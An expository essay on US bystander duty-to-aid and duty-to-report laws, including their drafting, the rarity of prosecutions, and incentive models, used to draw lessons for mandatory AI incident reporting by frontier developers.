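# Laws that require witnesses to notify the authorities, and what they can teach about mandatory AI incident reporting

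## What a notification duty is, and why compare witnesses with AI developers

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about a danger, a crime or an incident. Many such duties come with a job. Teachers, for example, must report signs of child abuse. About ten US states also impose one on ordinary witnesses, people who know of a danger but did not cause it and have no special tie to the victim. Many countries with civil-law systems, which rest on written codes more than on judges' past decisions, punish a witness who neither helps nor calls for help. Some of the American laws are more than fifty years old, and prosecutors almost never use them.

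California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws that place a similar duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These developers must report critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents. There has been little time to see whether companies will obey these laws or governments will enforce them, whereas witness laws have been in force for decades. If witness laws fail because of how legislators drafted them, an AI law could fail for the same reason. But witness laws offer a much weaker lesson about companies if the cause is that bystanders are frightened or confused.

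### The stranger's freedom to do nothing

American law on the subject starts from the common law, the rules that English and American judges built up case by case. Under the common law, a stranger has no duty to help. A person on a bridge who sees someone drowning below may legally walk on, even with a rope within reach. *Should Emergency Good Deeds Go Unpunished?* (2018), an article in the Rutgers Law Record, describes it as well settled that, without some special relationship, nobody has to protect another person's life or property, "even if the means with which to do so are at hand".

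Courts recognise exceptions to the rule that bystanders need not help. Parents must try to rescue their young children, and spouses must try to rescue each other. A contract can also create the duty, as when a babysitter agrees to look after a child. The exception that matters most for AI is that someone who puts another person in danger generally has to help, sometimes even if they were not careless. A driver who knocks down a cyclist, for example, cannot leave as a passer-by could.

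Statutes have limited the stranger's freedom not to act by imposing duties to aid and notification duties. A duty to aid requires reasonable help for a person in danger, and calling for help often satisfies it. Under the *Good Samaritan Law* in the Minnesota Statutes (2025), for instance, reasonable assistance may consist of getting, or trying to get, police or medical staff to come. Vermont and Rhode Island have duties to aid with very similar wording. Wisconsin's statute, as published by its legislature, lets a witness either summon assistance or provide it.

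A notification duty requires people only to provide information. It can also last longer than a duty to aid, because a report can still lead the police to an offender weeks later, when the victim no longer needs help. Ohio's law, *Failure to report a crime or knowledge of a death or burn injury* in the Ohio Revised Code (2025), covers any felony that "has been or is being committed". AI incident reporting is closer to a notification duty than to a duty to aid, since many reports will concern events that are already over.

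### Ten states, or twenty-nine

The usual list of witness laws covers ten states. *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes*, a table on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists them all, and the version below follows the current text of each statute.

| State | Trigger | Required act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Reasonably believes they saw the murder, rape or forcible sexual abuse of a child under 14 | Notify a peace officer | 6 months in jail, $1,500, or both |
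| Florida | Sees a sexual battery, with reasonable grounds to believe it is one | Report at once to a law enforcement officer | 1 year in jail |
| Hawaii | Is at the scene of a crime and knows the victim is suffering serious physical harm | Get, or try to get, police or medical aid | 30 days in jail, $1,000, or both |
| Massachusetts | Is at the scene and knows someone is the victim of rape, aggravated rape, murder, manslaughter or armed robbery | Report to law enforcement | $2,500 (minimum $500) |
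| Minnesota | Is at the scene of an emergency and knows someone faces or has suffered grave physical harm | Give reasonable assistance, which may be a call for help | $300 |
| Ohio | Knows of a felony, past or in progress | Report to law enforcement | Fourth-degree misdemeanor |
| Rhode Island (aid) | Same as Minnesota | Give reasonable assistance | 6 months in jail, $500, or both |
| Rhode Island (report) | Is at the scene and knows someone is the victim of sexual assault, murder, manslaughter or armed robbery | Report to law enforcement | 6 months in jail or $1,000 |
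| Vermont | Knows someone faces grave physical harm | Give reasonable assistance | $100 |
| Washington | Witnesses a violent offence or preparations for one, a sexual offence against a child, or a serious assault on a child | Notify police, prosecutors, medical help or other officials | Gross misdemeanor |
| Wisconsin | Knows a crime is under way and a victim faces bodily harm | Summon or provide assistance | 30 days in jail, $500, or both |

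Several of these statutes give only the grade of the offence, so the penalty amounts come from other sources. The figure for Hawaii comes from the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Protection Laws of Hawaii* (2023), which lists the state's general penalties for a petty misdemeanor. Minnesota's offence is also a petty misdemeanor, but that category is much less serious there. The top fine is $300 under *Maximum Penalties; Petty Misdemeanors* in the Minnesota Statutes (2024), and a petty misdemeanor is not a crime under court rules on the Minnesota Legislature's website. Oddly, Ohio treats silence about certain computer break-ins as a more serious offence (a second-degree misdemeanor) than silence about a murder (a fourth-degree misdemeanor).

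Guiora and Dyer (2020), in *Bystander Legislation*, also count ten states. The law professor Zachary Kaufman, in *Protectors of Predators or Prey* (2019), counts twenty-nine, along with Puerto Rico and federal law. The counts differ mostly because they exclude different laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's list omits special duties on groups such as doctors and teachers. Kaufman counts "Bad Samaritan laws", which he defines as any statutes that require people to help others in peril by intervening or notifying the authorities. He says the twenty-nine states have them "to varying degrees". His online database includes a Massachusetts law on hazing and statutes on reporting child abuse.

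Texas shows that the number of states with a notification law depends on how such a law is defined. *Professor Kaufman Says Bystanders Should Be Liable for Not Intervening*, from the University of Houston Law Center, lists three in Texas: on child abuse or neglect, on the aggravated sexual assault of a child, and on felonies that may have caused death or serious injury. A law on child abuse alone would not put a state on the list of ten, but the Texas felony law looks broader than the law in California, which is on the list. Ten is probably a little low for states whose laws bind the general public, and the count of twenty-nine covers a wider category.

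### The seven parts of a notification duty

Any notification duty has seven parts: the people it binds, the trigger, the knowledge standard, the recipient of the report, the deadline, the excuses and the penalty. Two laws that sound alike can differ in all seven.

Most witness laws bind any "person". Minnesota defines the word to include corporations, but the legislature probably had in mind the nearby provisions that protect rescuers from lawsuits. A law's trigger is the set of facts that must exist before the duty applies. Some states require a crime while others accept any emergency, and the choice can decide a case. The notes to *Duty to assist* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes record a 2013 decision about a person who climbed into an exhaust duct above a shopping mall's food court, got trapped and later died. The court held that Hawaii's duty did not apply, because no third party had done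 anything.

Many triggers also require the witness to be at the scene. In *Digital Age Samaritans*, Kaufman (2020) argues that such laws may miss people who watch a crime online. Kaufman studies a livestreamed sexual crime that more than 700 people viewed, and proposes a model statute that would cover virtual presence. An AI company also usually learns of trouble remotely, from logs and messages, so a trigger that required physical presence would rarely apply to it.

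The knowledge standard is what a person must know, or ought to have known, to be at fault for staying silent. Most of the ten states require actual knowledge. A witness who honestly mistakes a rape for consensual sex will usually not be liable, and under most of the statutes, according to *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes*, this is true even if the mistake was unreasonable. Wisconsin's courts require proof that the accused believed a crime was under way and that a victim was exposed to harm. But the state holds private detectives and security guards to a stricter standard, requiring them to report when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has committed a crime. A company that monitors its own systems for misuse is more like a guard than a passer-by.

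These laws tend to be loose about whom a witness must notify and how soon. *Duty of witness of offense against child or any violent offense* in the Revised Code of Washington (2023) lets a witness call the police, a prosecutor, medical help or "other public officials". *Reports of crimes to law enforcement officials*, from the Massachusetts General Court, requires a report "as soon as reasonably practicable", which leaves room to argue about whether a report was late. Ohio sets a fixed deadline for one kind of case. Since March 2025, anyone who knows that a licensed medical professional has committed a sexual offence against a patient must report it within thirty days.

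The most common excuse is danger to the witness. California and Florida also exempt close relatives of the victim or the offender (FindLaw, *California Code, Penal Code*; Florida Statutes, *Duty to report sexual battery; penalties*, 2026). Ohio protects many confidential relationships, including those between lawyers and clients and between journalists and sources. In Vermont and Wisconsin, a witness doesn't have to act if someone else is already helping. That excuse is sensible for a single emergency, but in a crowd it gives each person a reason to assume that someone else has called.

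### When a penalty changes a decision

The last of the seven parts, the penalty, matters only in combination with the chance of paying it. The simplest model of deterrence imagines someone moved by self-interest alone. Let *c* be the cost of reporting, *F* the penalty for silence and *p* the chance of having to pay that penalty. The person reports when

*c* < *p* × *F*

The product on the right is the expected penalty. *Emergency medical care* in the Vermont Statutes sets a maximum fine of $100 for a wilful violation. If a silent witness has a 1% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is 0.01 × $100, or $1. A phone call and an hour with the police cost nearly everyone more than that. To outweigh a cost of $50, Vermont would have to fine more than half of all silent witnesses or, with the chance still at 1%, set the fine above $5,000. The real chance is probably below 1%, since Kaufman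 found that violations of American witness laws are "seldom, if ever, charged or successfully prosecuted".

Real witnesses differ from this model. Most people who call an ambulance for a stranger act out of conscience, without thinking about a fine. Reputation matters too, because neighbours or employers may punish silence far more heavily than a court would. Trained staff often report out of habit, without weighing each case. A witness who has never heard of the duty cannot weigh its penalty, which is one reason Kaufman wants states to publicise these laws. Kaufman also points out that prosecutors can use the threat of a charge to get a reluctant witness to testify, a use of these laws that the model leaves out.

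The model is most useful where someone has a strong reason to keep quiet, as a company often does after an embarrassing incident.

### The developer as the source of the danger

AI incident reporting exists because a developer often learns of a failure before anyone else, and other people need the information. A prompt report lets a government warn those at risk or press for a system to be shut down in time to limit the harm. Developers train their models by similar methods, so a fault in one company's model may well exist in another's. Over the years, the reports also build a record of how AI systems fail, which regulators can use to check a company's assurances. That record should include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because they can expose the same weaknesses.

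Governments depend on developers to learn about AI incidents in much the same way that police depend on witnesses, because the authority cannot see the event and needs someone who can. Kaufman's database covers companies as well as bystanders. It includes *Reporting requirements of providers*, the federal law that requires online services to report child sexual exploitation once they have actual knowledge of it. *The Digital Samaritans*, an article in the Washington & Lee Law Review, suggests that livestreaming and advances in AI may make the old bystander laws outdated and turn users and platforms into the new Samaritans.

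The main difficulty with the comparison is that a witness did not cause the danger, while an AI developer usually did. This difference strengthens the case for a duty, since even the common law expects more of people who create a danger than of strangers. Similarly, Hawaii's courts have held since the early 1990s that the state's witness law also requires the perpetrator of a crime to get medical aid for the victim.

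It also makes silence much more attractive. A witness who reports loses some time and may feel some fear. A developer loses most from what follows the report, such as investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose an incident could cost a company $10 million in damages, and the chance of having to pay is 10% if the company stays silent and 60% if it reports. Reporting then costs the company an average of $5 million, not counting the work of preparing the report, which is far more than any fine in the table above.

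Witness laws offer little guidance on people who must report themselves. Ohio's thirty-day rule gives legal immunity to people who report in good faith, unless they are reporting themselves. A court in Wisconsin held in 1994 that the state's witness law does not force people to incriminate themselves, because they need not give their names. A developer can hardly report its own model anonymously. It is more like a witness when the danger comes from a user, for example when its staff read a customer's conversations with a chatbot and suspect that the customer is planning an attack.

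## Vermont's duty to aid a person in danger

Vermont's Duty to Aid the Endangered Act is about the easiest witness law to obey. It requires help only when helping is safe, and a phone call is often enough. The act has been in force since March 1968, but no one is known to have paid its $100 fine. Some possible reasons for this apply only to bystanders, but others could weaken any duty to notify the authorities.

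### A law written for doctors

The act began as a "Good Samaritan" bill, meant to protect people who help in an emergency from lawsuits over honest mistakes. By 1967 about 60% of states had such laws. Vermont's legislature had passed one in 1965 for doctors and other licensed medical workers, but the governor vetoed it. When legislators tried again in January 1967, a doctor told them of "a developing fear" of lawsuits among medical people, according to *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act*, a 1982 Vermont Law Review article that shares the law's name. An ambulance operator testified that doctors had refused to help at accidents, and that his company had voted to suspend operations unless the state protected it. Nobody at the hearings could name a rescuer whom a Vermont court had held liable.

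James Oakes, Vermont's attorney general, recommended punishing people who failed to help, without protecting rescuers from lawsuits. Some opponents of the bill also wanted a penalty. The legislators knew that France, Germany and the Netherlands already had such penalties, and they combined the penalty with the protection. The law fines people who wilfully give no help and protects those who give reasonable help from lawsuits, unless they are grossly negligent or expect payment.

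This history explains why the act is so hard to find. It is in a chapter on time limits for lawsuits, under the heading "Emergency medical care", rather than in Vermont's criminal code. The legislature seems to have cared more about reassuring people who help than about punishing those who don't.

### The act clause by clause

The duty applies to a person who "knows that another is exposed to grave physical harm". As in most of the ten states, it requires actual knowledge. In 1972 a federal court refused to apply the act in a dispute between two railway companies, partly because it covers only physical harm to people. Because the victim must be in danger now, the duty seems to end when the danger does, so a witness need not go to the police the next day to report an attack.

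Vermont's law does not require the witness to be at the scene, so if read literally, it could cover someone who watches an attack on a livestream.

Witnesses need not help if doing so would put them in danger, if it would interfere with "important duties owed to others", or if other people are already helping. The act doesn't define "important duties", but a parent who would have to leave a toddler beside a busy road surely has one. The third exception doesn't cover a witness who merely assumes that someone else has called, though that witness would probably escape the fine anyway, because it applies only to wilful violations.

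The fine is awkward to collect. Vermont's Supreme Court had held in an earlier traffic case that a law that imposes a fine creates a criminal offence. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* concludes that a silent witness would therefore have the usual rights of a criminal defendant, including a jury trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor would have to meet those requirements to obtain a fine of at most $100. By comparison, drivers who left the scene of an accident without helping could be fined up to $2,000 at the time, and prosecutors had convicted many of them.

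Vermont's legislators still treat the duty as real. Under the state's assisted-dying law, a terminally ill patient who takes a lethal dose does not count as a person exposed to grave physical harm (FindLaw, *No duty to aid*, 2024). The Vermont General Assembly has also specified that its defibrillator law creates no duty to act under the 1968 statute.

### When a phone call is enough

The act requires "reasonable assistance" but does not define it. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* reads the phrase broadly enough to include calling for help or leaving the scene to find it. The law probably requires only a call when a witness can't safely do more, for instance if the victim is in deep water or in a fight.

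Calling for help would probably not be enough if the witness could end the danger at once. Christopher Roberts, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asks students to imagine a person who watches a baby drown in two inches of water. Someone who phoned for an ambulance but left the baby in the water would hardly have given reasonable assistance. No Vermont court has had to decide when a call is enough.

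Minnesota and Rhode Island also require reasonable assistance, though Rhode Island excuses witnesses if helping would endanger themselves or anyone else. Calling for help is always enough in Hawaii and in Wisconsin, whose duty dates from the Wisconsin Legislature's *Duty to aid endangered crime victim*, a 1983 act. But the duties in those two states apply only when there is a crime, so neither would protect a baby who had fallen into a fountain by accident.

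### Five witnesses in Vermont, one in Wisconsin

The best-known decision on Vermont's act came from the prosecution of an attacker. In June 1979 a man knocked his son to the ground outside their house and kicked him repeatedly in the side and head. Five people saw some or all of the attack, and apparently none of them stepped in or called for help. At his trial the father argued that if he had been trying to injure his son seriously, any reasonable person would have stopped him. The judge told the jury that bystanders have no duty to stop a fight, and the jury convicted him.

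On appeal, the father claimed that the 1968 act created such a duty. The state's lawyers replied that it created no duty to aid at all. In *State v. Joyce* (1981), the Supreme Court of Vermont rejected both arguments and upheld the conviction. It held that the act requires people to help in some circumstances, but not to intervene in a fight, because a fight always puts the rescuer in danger.

The judges did not decide whether the five witnesses should have called the police. A call would have put them in much less danger than a fight, so they may well have broken the law. But the prosecution needed their testimony to convict the father, which was a good reason not to charge them.

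Wisconsin prosecutors did charge a witness, Karie LaPlante. In January 1992 she held a party, and a guest who was going to assault a young woman told her so beforehand. Seven people later beat the woman outside the house while LaPlante watched. The victim's friend got her to a neighbour's home and called for help. A jury convicted LaPlante of failing to aid a victim. In *State v. LaPlante* (1994), the Court of Appeals of Wisconsin rejected her argument that the law was too vague.

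The case was unusually easy to prove because several guests had seen LaPlante standing there and she had heard about the attack in advance. The court also helped prosecutors by citing an earlier Wisconsin decision that treats deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, and by holding that defendants who rely on an exception, such as danger to themselves, must raise and prove it.

That second point matters because fear is the obvious defence. Ken Levy, a law professor who supports these laws, told the journalist Jen Fifield that accused witnesses will say they feared for their lives (*Why It's Hard to Punish 'Bad Samaritans'*). In Wisconsin the accused has to show that this was true. The court decided this partly because the exceptions are in a separate part of the statute. Vermont's exceptions are in the same sentence as the duty, so a Vermont prosecutor might have to disprove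 them.

This case also produced the 1994 ruling that Wisconsin's law does not force people to incriminate themselves. LaPlante had relied on a 1985 case in Ohio, where prosecutors had charged a woman with failing to report that her live-in boyfriend had raped her daughter. The Ohio court held that the charge infringed her right against self-incrimination. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin distinguished the two laws because Ohio's required information about a felony, while LaPlante could have phoned for help without explaining why the victim was hurt. An AI incident report is closer to what Ohio required, because a regulator will want to know what went wrong.

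### The search for prosecutions

The claim that Vermont has never used its law rests on less evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* based it on four telephone interviews on 20 March 1981. One was with the office supervisor of the state's Criminal Information Center, who said that all records of such prosecutions crossed her desk and that she knew of none. The others were with three of Vermont's county prosecutors, who also knew of none. Prosecutors' offices had received no complaints about violations, and one of the three said a complaint from a private citizen would compel them to act.

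Mondaq's later article *Duty to rescue tragic subway death raises questions of criminal law*, which draws on a 2006 study by the law professor David Hyman, also reports no apparent prosecutions in Vermont, Minnesota or Rhode Island. In 2017 Roberts likewise told Fifield that prosecutions and lawsuits under such laws were rare or non-existent.

None of this is a full search of court records. A case that ended in a guilty plea and a small fine could easily have gone unnoticed, and LaPlante's is well known largely because she appealed. There may have been a handful of other cases, but hundreds are much less likely.

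### Hyman's count of rescues

Perhaps witnesses hardly ever break these laws. Hyman's *Rescue Without Law*, published in the Texas Law Review, is the main attempt to find out. Hyman spent more than four years gathering cases from 1994 to 2004. The non-rescues, in which someone could have helped but chose not to, came from news reports and other sources. The rescues came from the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about twenty other organisations that give awards for rescue or heroism. *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, a summary from the University of Illinois, Hyman's employer at the time, gives the main results.

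Hyman found an average of 1.7 non-rescues a year in the whole United States, compared with 263 risky rescues, in which people risked their own safety, and 1,003 non-risky ones, such as giving first aid. Rescues outnumbered non-rescues by about 740 to 1.

About 100 people a year died while trying to save someone else, six times the number who died from non-rescue in the entire decade. That implies roughly 17 deaths from non-rescue in ten years. Mondaq quotes Hyman's own ratio as about 70 proven deaths of rescuers for each proven death from non-rescue.

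Hyman argues that a law that leads more people to attempt water rescues could kill more people than it saves. But this objection is weak against a duty that a phone call can satisfy. Hyman told the news site ATTN that a duty to notify professional rescuers is "much more defensible" than a duty to assist.

Hyman also compared states. Only Vermont, Minnesota and Rhode Island had a general duty to rescue during the study, and he found no evidence that their laws had changed the number of rescues or non-rescues. The comparison was unlikely to detect an effect on non-rescues, because the three states had only a little over 2% of the US population in 2000. Even if their laws had no effect, they would be expected to have fewer than one of Hyman's non-rescue cases every ten years, so finding none would not show whether the laws worked. The same share of rescues would be about 30 a year, enough to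 reveal a large effect, but a difference might only mean that people in some states nominate their neighbours for more awards.

### Violations that nobody can prove

The study's greatest weakness is that it could count only the non-rescues that became public. Rescues are easier to find because there is often a grateful survivor and sometimes a medal, whereas there may be no one left who knows that someone walked past a dying stranger. Hyman acknowledged to Fifield that many non-rescues probably go unreported, and the law professor Eugene Volokh added that people who fail to help usually "just remain mum". Volokh also suspects that a reporting duty makes this worse, since witnesses who didn't report at once may fear being prosecuted if they come forward later.

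Hyman's count of rescues is also incomplete, because few people win an award for phoning an ambulance, which may be all that Vermont's law requires. The true ratio could be higher or lower than 740 to 1.

French convictions give some reason to think that Hyman missed many cases. In 1962, French courts imprisoned 52 people and fined 12 for failing to help, under a law much like Vermont's, even though France had about a sixth of the population that the United States had during Hyman's study. The French cases may include conduct that Hyman would not have counted, but it is still hard to believe that Americans fail to help only once or twice a year.

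Proven cases are the right ones to count, though, when explaining the lack of prosecutions, because prosecutors can act only on what they can prove. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, Hyman described his aim as measuring the "provable frequency" of rescue and non-rescue. Vermont has about 0.2% of the country's people, so at Hyman's national rate it would have one proven non-rescue roughly every 270 years. If the real number of non-rescues were a hundred times higher, Vermont would have one about every three years, but most would leave no evidence.

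So the lack of enforcement is partly due to how few violations can be proved, and in a state as small as Vermont that may explain most of it. There must be another cause too, because the father's trial revealed five people who may have broken the law, and none of them is known to have been charged.

Better evidence could change this. In July 2017 a group of Florida teenagers filmed a man drowning in a pond, mocked him and posted the video online. Florida had no general duty to help, so their failure to do so was not a crime. Under Vermont's law, the video would have been strong evidence of what they knew and failed to do. Hyman expects such videos to make prosecutions easier. AI developers already create similar evidence in the ordinary course of business, because their systems keep logs and their staff discuss problems in writing.

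## Massachusetts and the duty to report named crimes

Vermont's act protects anyone in grave physical danger, whatever the cause. Massachusetts has a narrower law, which requires witnesses to report five named crimes to the police. Florida, Ohio, Washington and California have similar laws. Convictions under these laws seem to be about as rare as convictions for failing to help a stranger, even though a duty to report ought to be easier to enforce, since the police usually investigate the crime anyway and may come across people who kept quiet. Eugene Volokh argues that these laws make some witnesses less willing to talk.

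### From a New Bedford tavern to a statute

In March 1983, a group of men raped a young woman in a tavern in New Bedford, Massachusetts. According to public accounts, other customers cheered and nobody called the police. The woman escaped into the street and stopped a passing truck. The case later inspired the film *The Accused*. Customers who had only watched had broken no law.

The Massachusetts legislature passed a reporting law the same year and has not changed it since. The law, *Section 40*, covers murder, manslaughter, armed robbery, rape and aggravated rape. It applies to people who are at the scene and know that someone is the victim of one of these crimes.

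The list fits some crimes badly. Murder and manslaughter both require a death, and the list includes neither attempted murder nor serious assault. Someone who watches a savage beating cannot know that it is a murder while the victim is still alive. Read literally, the law may not require the witness to report it until the victim has died, when it is too late for medical help.

The witness must also know what is happening, so a customer in the New Bedford tavern could have claimed to believe the woman had consented. The law doesn't cover people who learn of the crime later, because the witness must be at the scene. If one of the attackers had boasted to a workmate the next morning, the workmate would not have had to report it.

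Witnesses need to report only as far as they can without danger to themselves or others. Calling from a bar full of the attackers' friends could well be dangerous, but calling later from home usually isn't. This exception therefore probably delays the duty more often than it removes it, though fear of revenge can last for months.

A witness must report the crime "as soon as reasonably practicable". The statute has no provision for a witness who misses that moment and wants to report later. The penalty for failing to report is a fine of $500 to $2,500, with no jail term. The minimum stops a judge from imposing a token fine.

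### Four other versions of the duty

The other four states changed most of these conditions, including the excuses.

| State | How the witness must learn of the crime | Excuse for danger | Excuse for relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Is at the scene | Danger to the witness or others | None |
| Florida | Observes it | Any threat of physical violence to the witness | Close relatives of the offender or victim |
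| Ohio | In any way | None | Information that would tend to incriminate immediate family |
| Washington | Witnesses it | Reasonable belief that a report would put the witness, family or household in immediate physical danger | Only legally privileged relationships |
| California | Observes it | Reasonable fear for the safety of the witness or family | Relatives of the offender or victim |

Ohio's duty is by far the broadest. The Ohio Revised Code's *Failure to report a crime or knowledge of a death* (2025) applies to anyone who knows of a felony, however they found out. Possessing cocaine is a felony in Ohio, so a person who knows that a friend keeps some at home is probably breaking the law by saying nothing. The police are unlikely to want all those reports. A duty this broad leaves prosecutors to decide which failures to report count as crimes, and citizens have little chance of predicting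 those decisions.

Florida's duty to report covers only sexual battery, but a violation is hard to prove. The Florida Statutes define the offence by six conditions, one of which is that the witness would not have faced "any threat of physical violence" for seeking help. A prosecutor may therefore have to show that there was no threat, and Vermont's wording creates the same difficulty.

The duty in the Revised Code of Washington can begin before anyone gets hurt, because it covers preparations for a violent offence as well as the offence itself. A report at that stage is most useful to the police, but the witness is least certain then, since someone loading a gun into a car may be going hunting.

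California's law followed the murder of Sherrice Iverson, a seven-year-old from Los Angeles. In May 1997 Jeremy Strohmeyer sexually assaulted and strangled her in the restroom of a casino in Primm, Nevada. Strohmeyer's friend David Cash followed them in, saw part of the attack and walked out. Cash never told the police, even after Strohmeyer confessed to him. Nevada law did not require him to report the crime, so prosecutors did not charge him. California's legislators responded in 1999 by requiring witnesses to report the murder, rape or forcible sexual abuse of a child under 14.

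That age limit soon mattered in a case in Richmond, California, where several men raped a 16-year-old girl outside a school dance in October 2009. The police thought there were up to ten attackers and 15 to 20 onlookers, some of whom laughed and took photographs, according to the California Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *Bill Analysis* (2010). Anyone who had joined in or encouraged the attackers could face up to nine years in prison for rape in concert, but those who merely watched had no duty to report the rape, because the victim was two years over the age limit.

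Within three months, legislators introduced two bills to remove the age limit. One covered all the listed crimes, and the other, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1641* (2010), covered rape. Neither changed the law, and the text FindLaw gives as current in January 2026 still applies only when the victim is under 14.

Massachusetts and California both wrote their triggers with a recent outrage in mind. Such a law will cover a repeat of the same case, but it may not cover one that differs in a detail nobody considered, such as the victim's age.

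### Charges, convictions and bargains

In Stanford Law School's *Turning Bystanders into Upstanders Amid Sexual Crimes* (2018), an interview about his research, Zachary Kaufman said he had found no reported cases under the Massachusetts law in the legal database Westlaw. The state attorney general's office would not answer on the record. A spokesperson for the district attorney whose area includes Boston said the office could not recall ever filing a charge. Finding no cases after 35 years is striking, although these sources might have missed a charge that ended in a quiet guilty plea elsewhere in the state.

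An older survey supports the same conclusion. *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* (Volokh, 1999) cites a questionnaire that law professor Daniel Yeager sent to 387 prosecutors in eight states with duties to aid or report. None of the 139 who replied could recall filing a complaint. But nearly two-thirds did not reply, and the survey clearly missed some cases. Ohio prosecutors had charged a mother in the 1980s with failing to report her daughter's rape, and had also convicted a pharmacist.

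A pharmacist failed to report a theft of drugs from his shop. After a later theft he called the police promptly, and they found out about the earlier one. He was sentenced to 30 days in jail, according to a 1987 Ohio court decision. The sentence gives pharmacists a clear reason to report every theft, but one who has already let a theft pass could reasonably conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about the next one.

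The lack of charges is partly because prosecutors have better uses for their time. Kaufman (2023), in *Police Policing Police*, suggests that investigators and prosecutors may be more willing to spend resources on felonies than on misdemeanors, and that charging both together can cause legal and logistical problems. A case with many onlookers is also expensive to investigate and might end in only a small fine for each of them.

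Prosecutors can also use these laws without charging anyone under them. In 2012 two teenagers raped a 16-year-old girl in Steubenville, Ohio. Kaufman told Stanford Law School that three witnesses could have faced charges for failing to report the rape, but that prosecutors gave them immunity in exchange for testimony that helped convict both attackers. He believes that many similar deals never become public. If so, prosecutors use these laws more than the number of charges suggests.

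It is hard to tell how much the reporting law contributed in Steubenville, because the witnesses may also have feared other charges. The evidence was also unusually good, because teenagers had photographed the girl and discussed the attack in text messages. Volokh expects few such cases. To threaten a witness with prosecution, a prosecutor must already be able to prove that the witness was there and understood what was happening, and often only the witness can supply that proof. Still, even an occasional rape conviction is worth more than fining a bystander, so this leverage over witnesses is probably the strongest practical argument for keeping the laws.

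### Why a late witness may stay silent for good

Volokh mainly objects that these laws treat silence as a single decision made at the scene, when many witnesses reconsider later. He divides witnesses into five types. Good Samaritans call the police without a law. Hopelessly Bad Samaritans will not call even if the law requires it. Legally Swayable Samaritans call only because the law requires it. Delayed Samaritans keep quiet at first, perhaps from panic or loyalty, and then change their minds. Passive Samaritans never call but would answer honestly if the police came to the door.

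The law does good only by influencing the Legally Swayable, and Volokh doubts that there are many of them, because a person who ignores a stranger's distress is unlikely to respond to a statute, especially when nobody will probably find out. The law does harm through its effect on the Delayed and the Passive. Volokh imagines a man who sees a neighbour seriously abusing a child and does nothing because he is unsure whether it is any of his business. The next day he sees the child's black eye. He could ordinarily call the police without incriminating himself, but if a law had required him to report the abuse when he saw it, calling now would mean confessing to a crime.

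The simple model of deterrence shows how the same penalty can work in both directions. Let *p* be the chance that a witness who stays silent has to pay the penalty *F*, and let *q* be the chance that a witness who comes forward late has to pay it. Before the deadline, the law gives the witness a reason to report worth *p* × *F*. After the deadline, it gives a reason to stay silent worth

(*q* − *p*) × *F*

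Suppose the fine is $2,500, and a silent witness has a 1% chance of being fined while a late one has a 20% chance. On the night of the crime, the law makes reporting $25 more attractive than silence. A week later, it makes silence $475 more attractive than reporting. Raising the fine does not help, because both amounts grow in proportion. The law encourages late reports only if late witnesses are less likely to be fined than silent ones, so the state has to catch more silent witnesses or punish fewer late ones.

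An obvious reply is that hardly anyone knows these laws exist. Volokh accepts this, but points out that a duty witnesses have never heard of won't get them to report promptly either. Others may trust prosecutors to be merciful. Volokh answers that people ashamed of what they did may not want to rely on that mercy, and that nobody will report out of fear of a law that everyone expects to go unenforced.

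Nobody has measured the effect. Volokh admits that he has no data and that such data would be hard to get, because there is no record of witnesses who never come forward. A prompt call can save a life, while a late one usually helps only to catch the offender, so the law could lose more reports than it gains and still do some good. His argument shows that the penalty gives late witnesses a reason to stay silent, but we can only guess whether enough of them do so to outweigh the benefit. Both effects are probably small in a state like Massachusetts, which has no known prosecutions.

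When California considered extending its law after the Richmond rape, though, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Public Safety warned that a witness who had failed to report would become a suspect. Such a witness could refuse to answer questions, and any immunity deal would give defence lawyers a way to attack the witness's testimony. The staff went too far in saying that a person who calls to report a crime also becomes a suspect, since someone who calls promptly has obeyed the law. Their reasoning about witnesses who come forward late matches Volokh's.

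The Riverside Sheriffs' Association drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. It supported the bill partly because, without a duty to report, the police could not take the Richmond onlookers in for questioning. Both sides could be right about different people, since staying silent is risky for an onlooker whose face appears in a photograph but safer than speaking for one whom nobody has identified.

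Volokh makes an exception for doctors, who in many states must report gunshot and stab wounds. A doctor who keeps quiet is much more likely to be found out than a bystander, because the hospital keeps records, colleagues know about the treatment, and the patient may tell the police. Doctors also tend to stay silent out of professional loyalty to patients, which Volokh thinks a law can override more easily than callousness or family loyalty. An AI developer resembles the doctor more than the bystander, as long as its staff keep honest records and feel free to talk.

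### Second chances and exemptions

The most direct remedy is to stop punishing people who come forward late. Prosecutors can already offer immunity, but only to witnesses they know about. A rule that protected everyone who volunteered information would cover the Delayed Samaritans but not the Passive ones, who speak only when the police ask. Volokh's colleague Peter Arenella therefore suggested a "second chance" defence for anyone who volunteers information or answers police questions. Volokh has little objection to this, and notes that it would turn the duty to report into something closer to a duty to cooperate with an investigation.

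A second chance to report removes much of the pressure to call at once, and that pressure matters most while the victim is still in danger. Immunity from prosecution also does not stop the victim from suing. Volokh thinks many people fear losing their savings or home in a lawsuit more than they fear a small fine. A company that has caused an accident would have even more reason to think that way.

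Kaufman would excuse some witnesses and pursue the rest more actively. In a 2019 article, he exempts six groups: survivors of the crime, people in whom a survivor confided, people unaware of what was happening, children, people in danger and people who would incriminate themselves. He wants prosecutors to charge everyone else or use the threat of a charge to obtain testimony. He also proposes prizes for people who step in. The American Civil Liberties Union made a similar argument against the California bill, saying that the state should reward people who report crimes and protect them from harm.

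Most of these exemptions are sensible for bystanders, but the one for self-incrimination would make a reporting law ineffective for AI developers, whose reports often concern failures of their own systems. A narrower approach is to keep the duty to report but protect incriminating information. According to the Delaware Valley Journal, Kaufman suggests that a law could let witnesses leave out facts that incriminate them, or meet the duty by summoning help other than the police.

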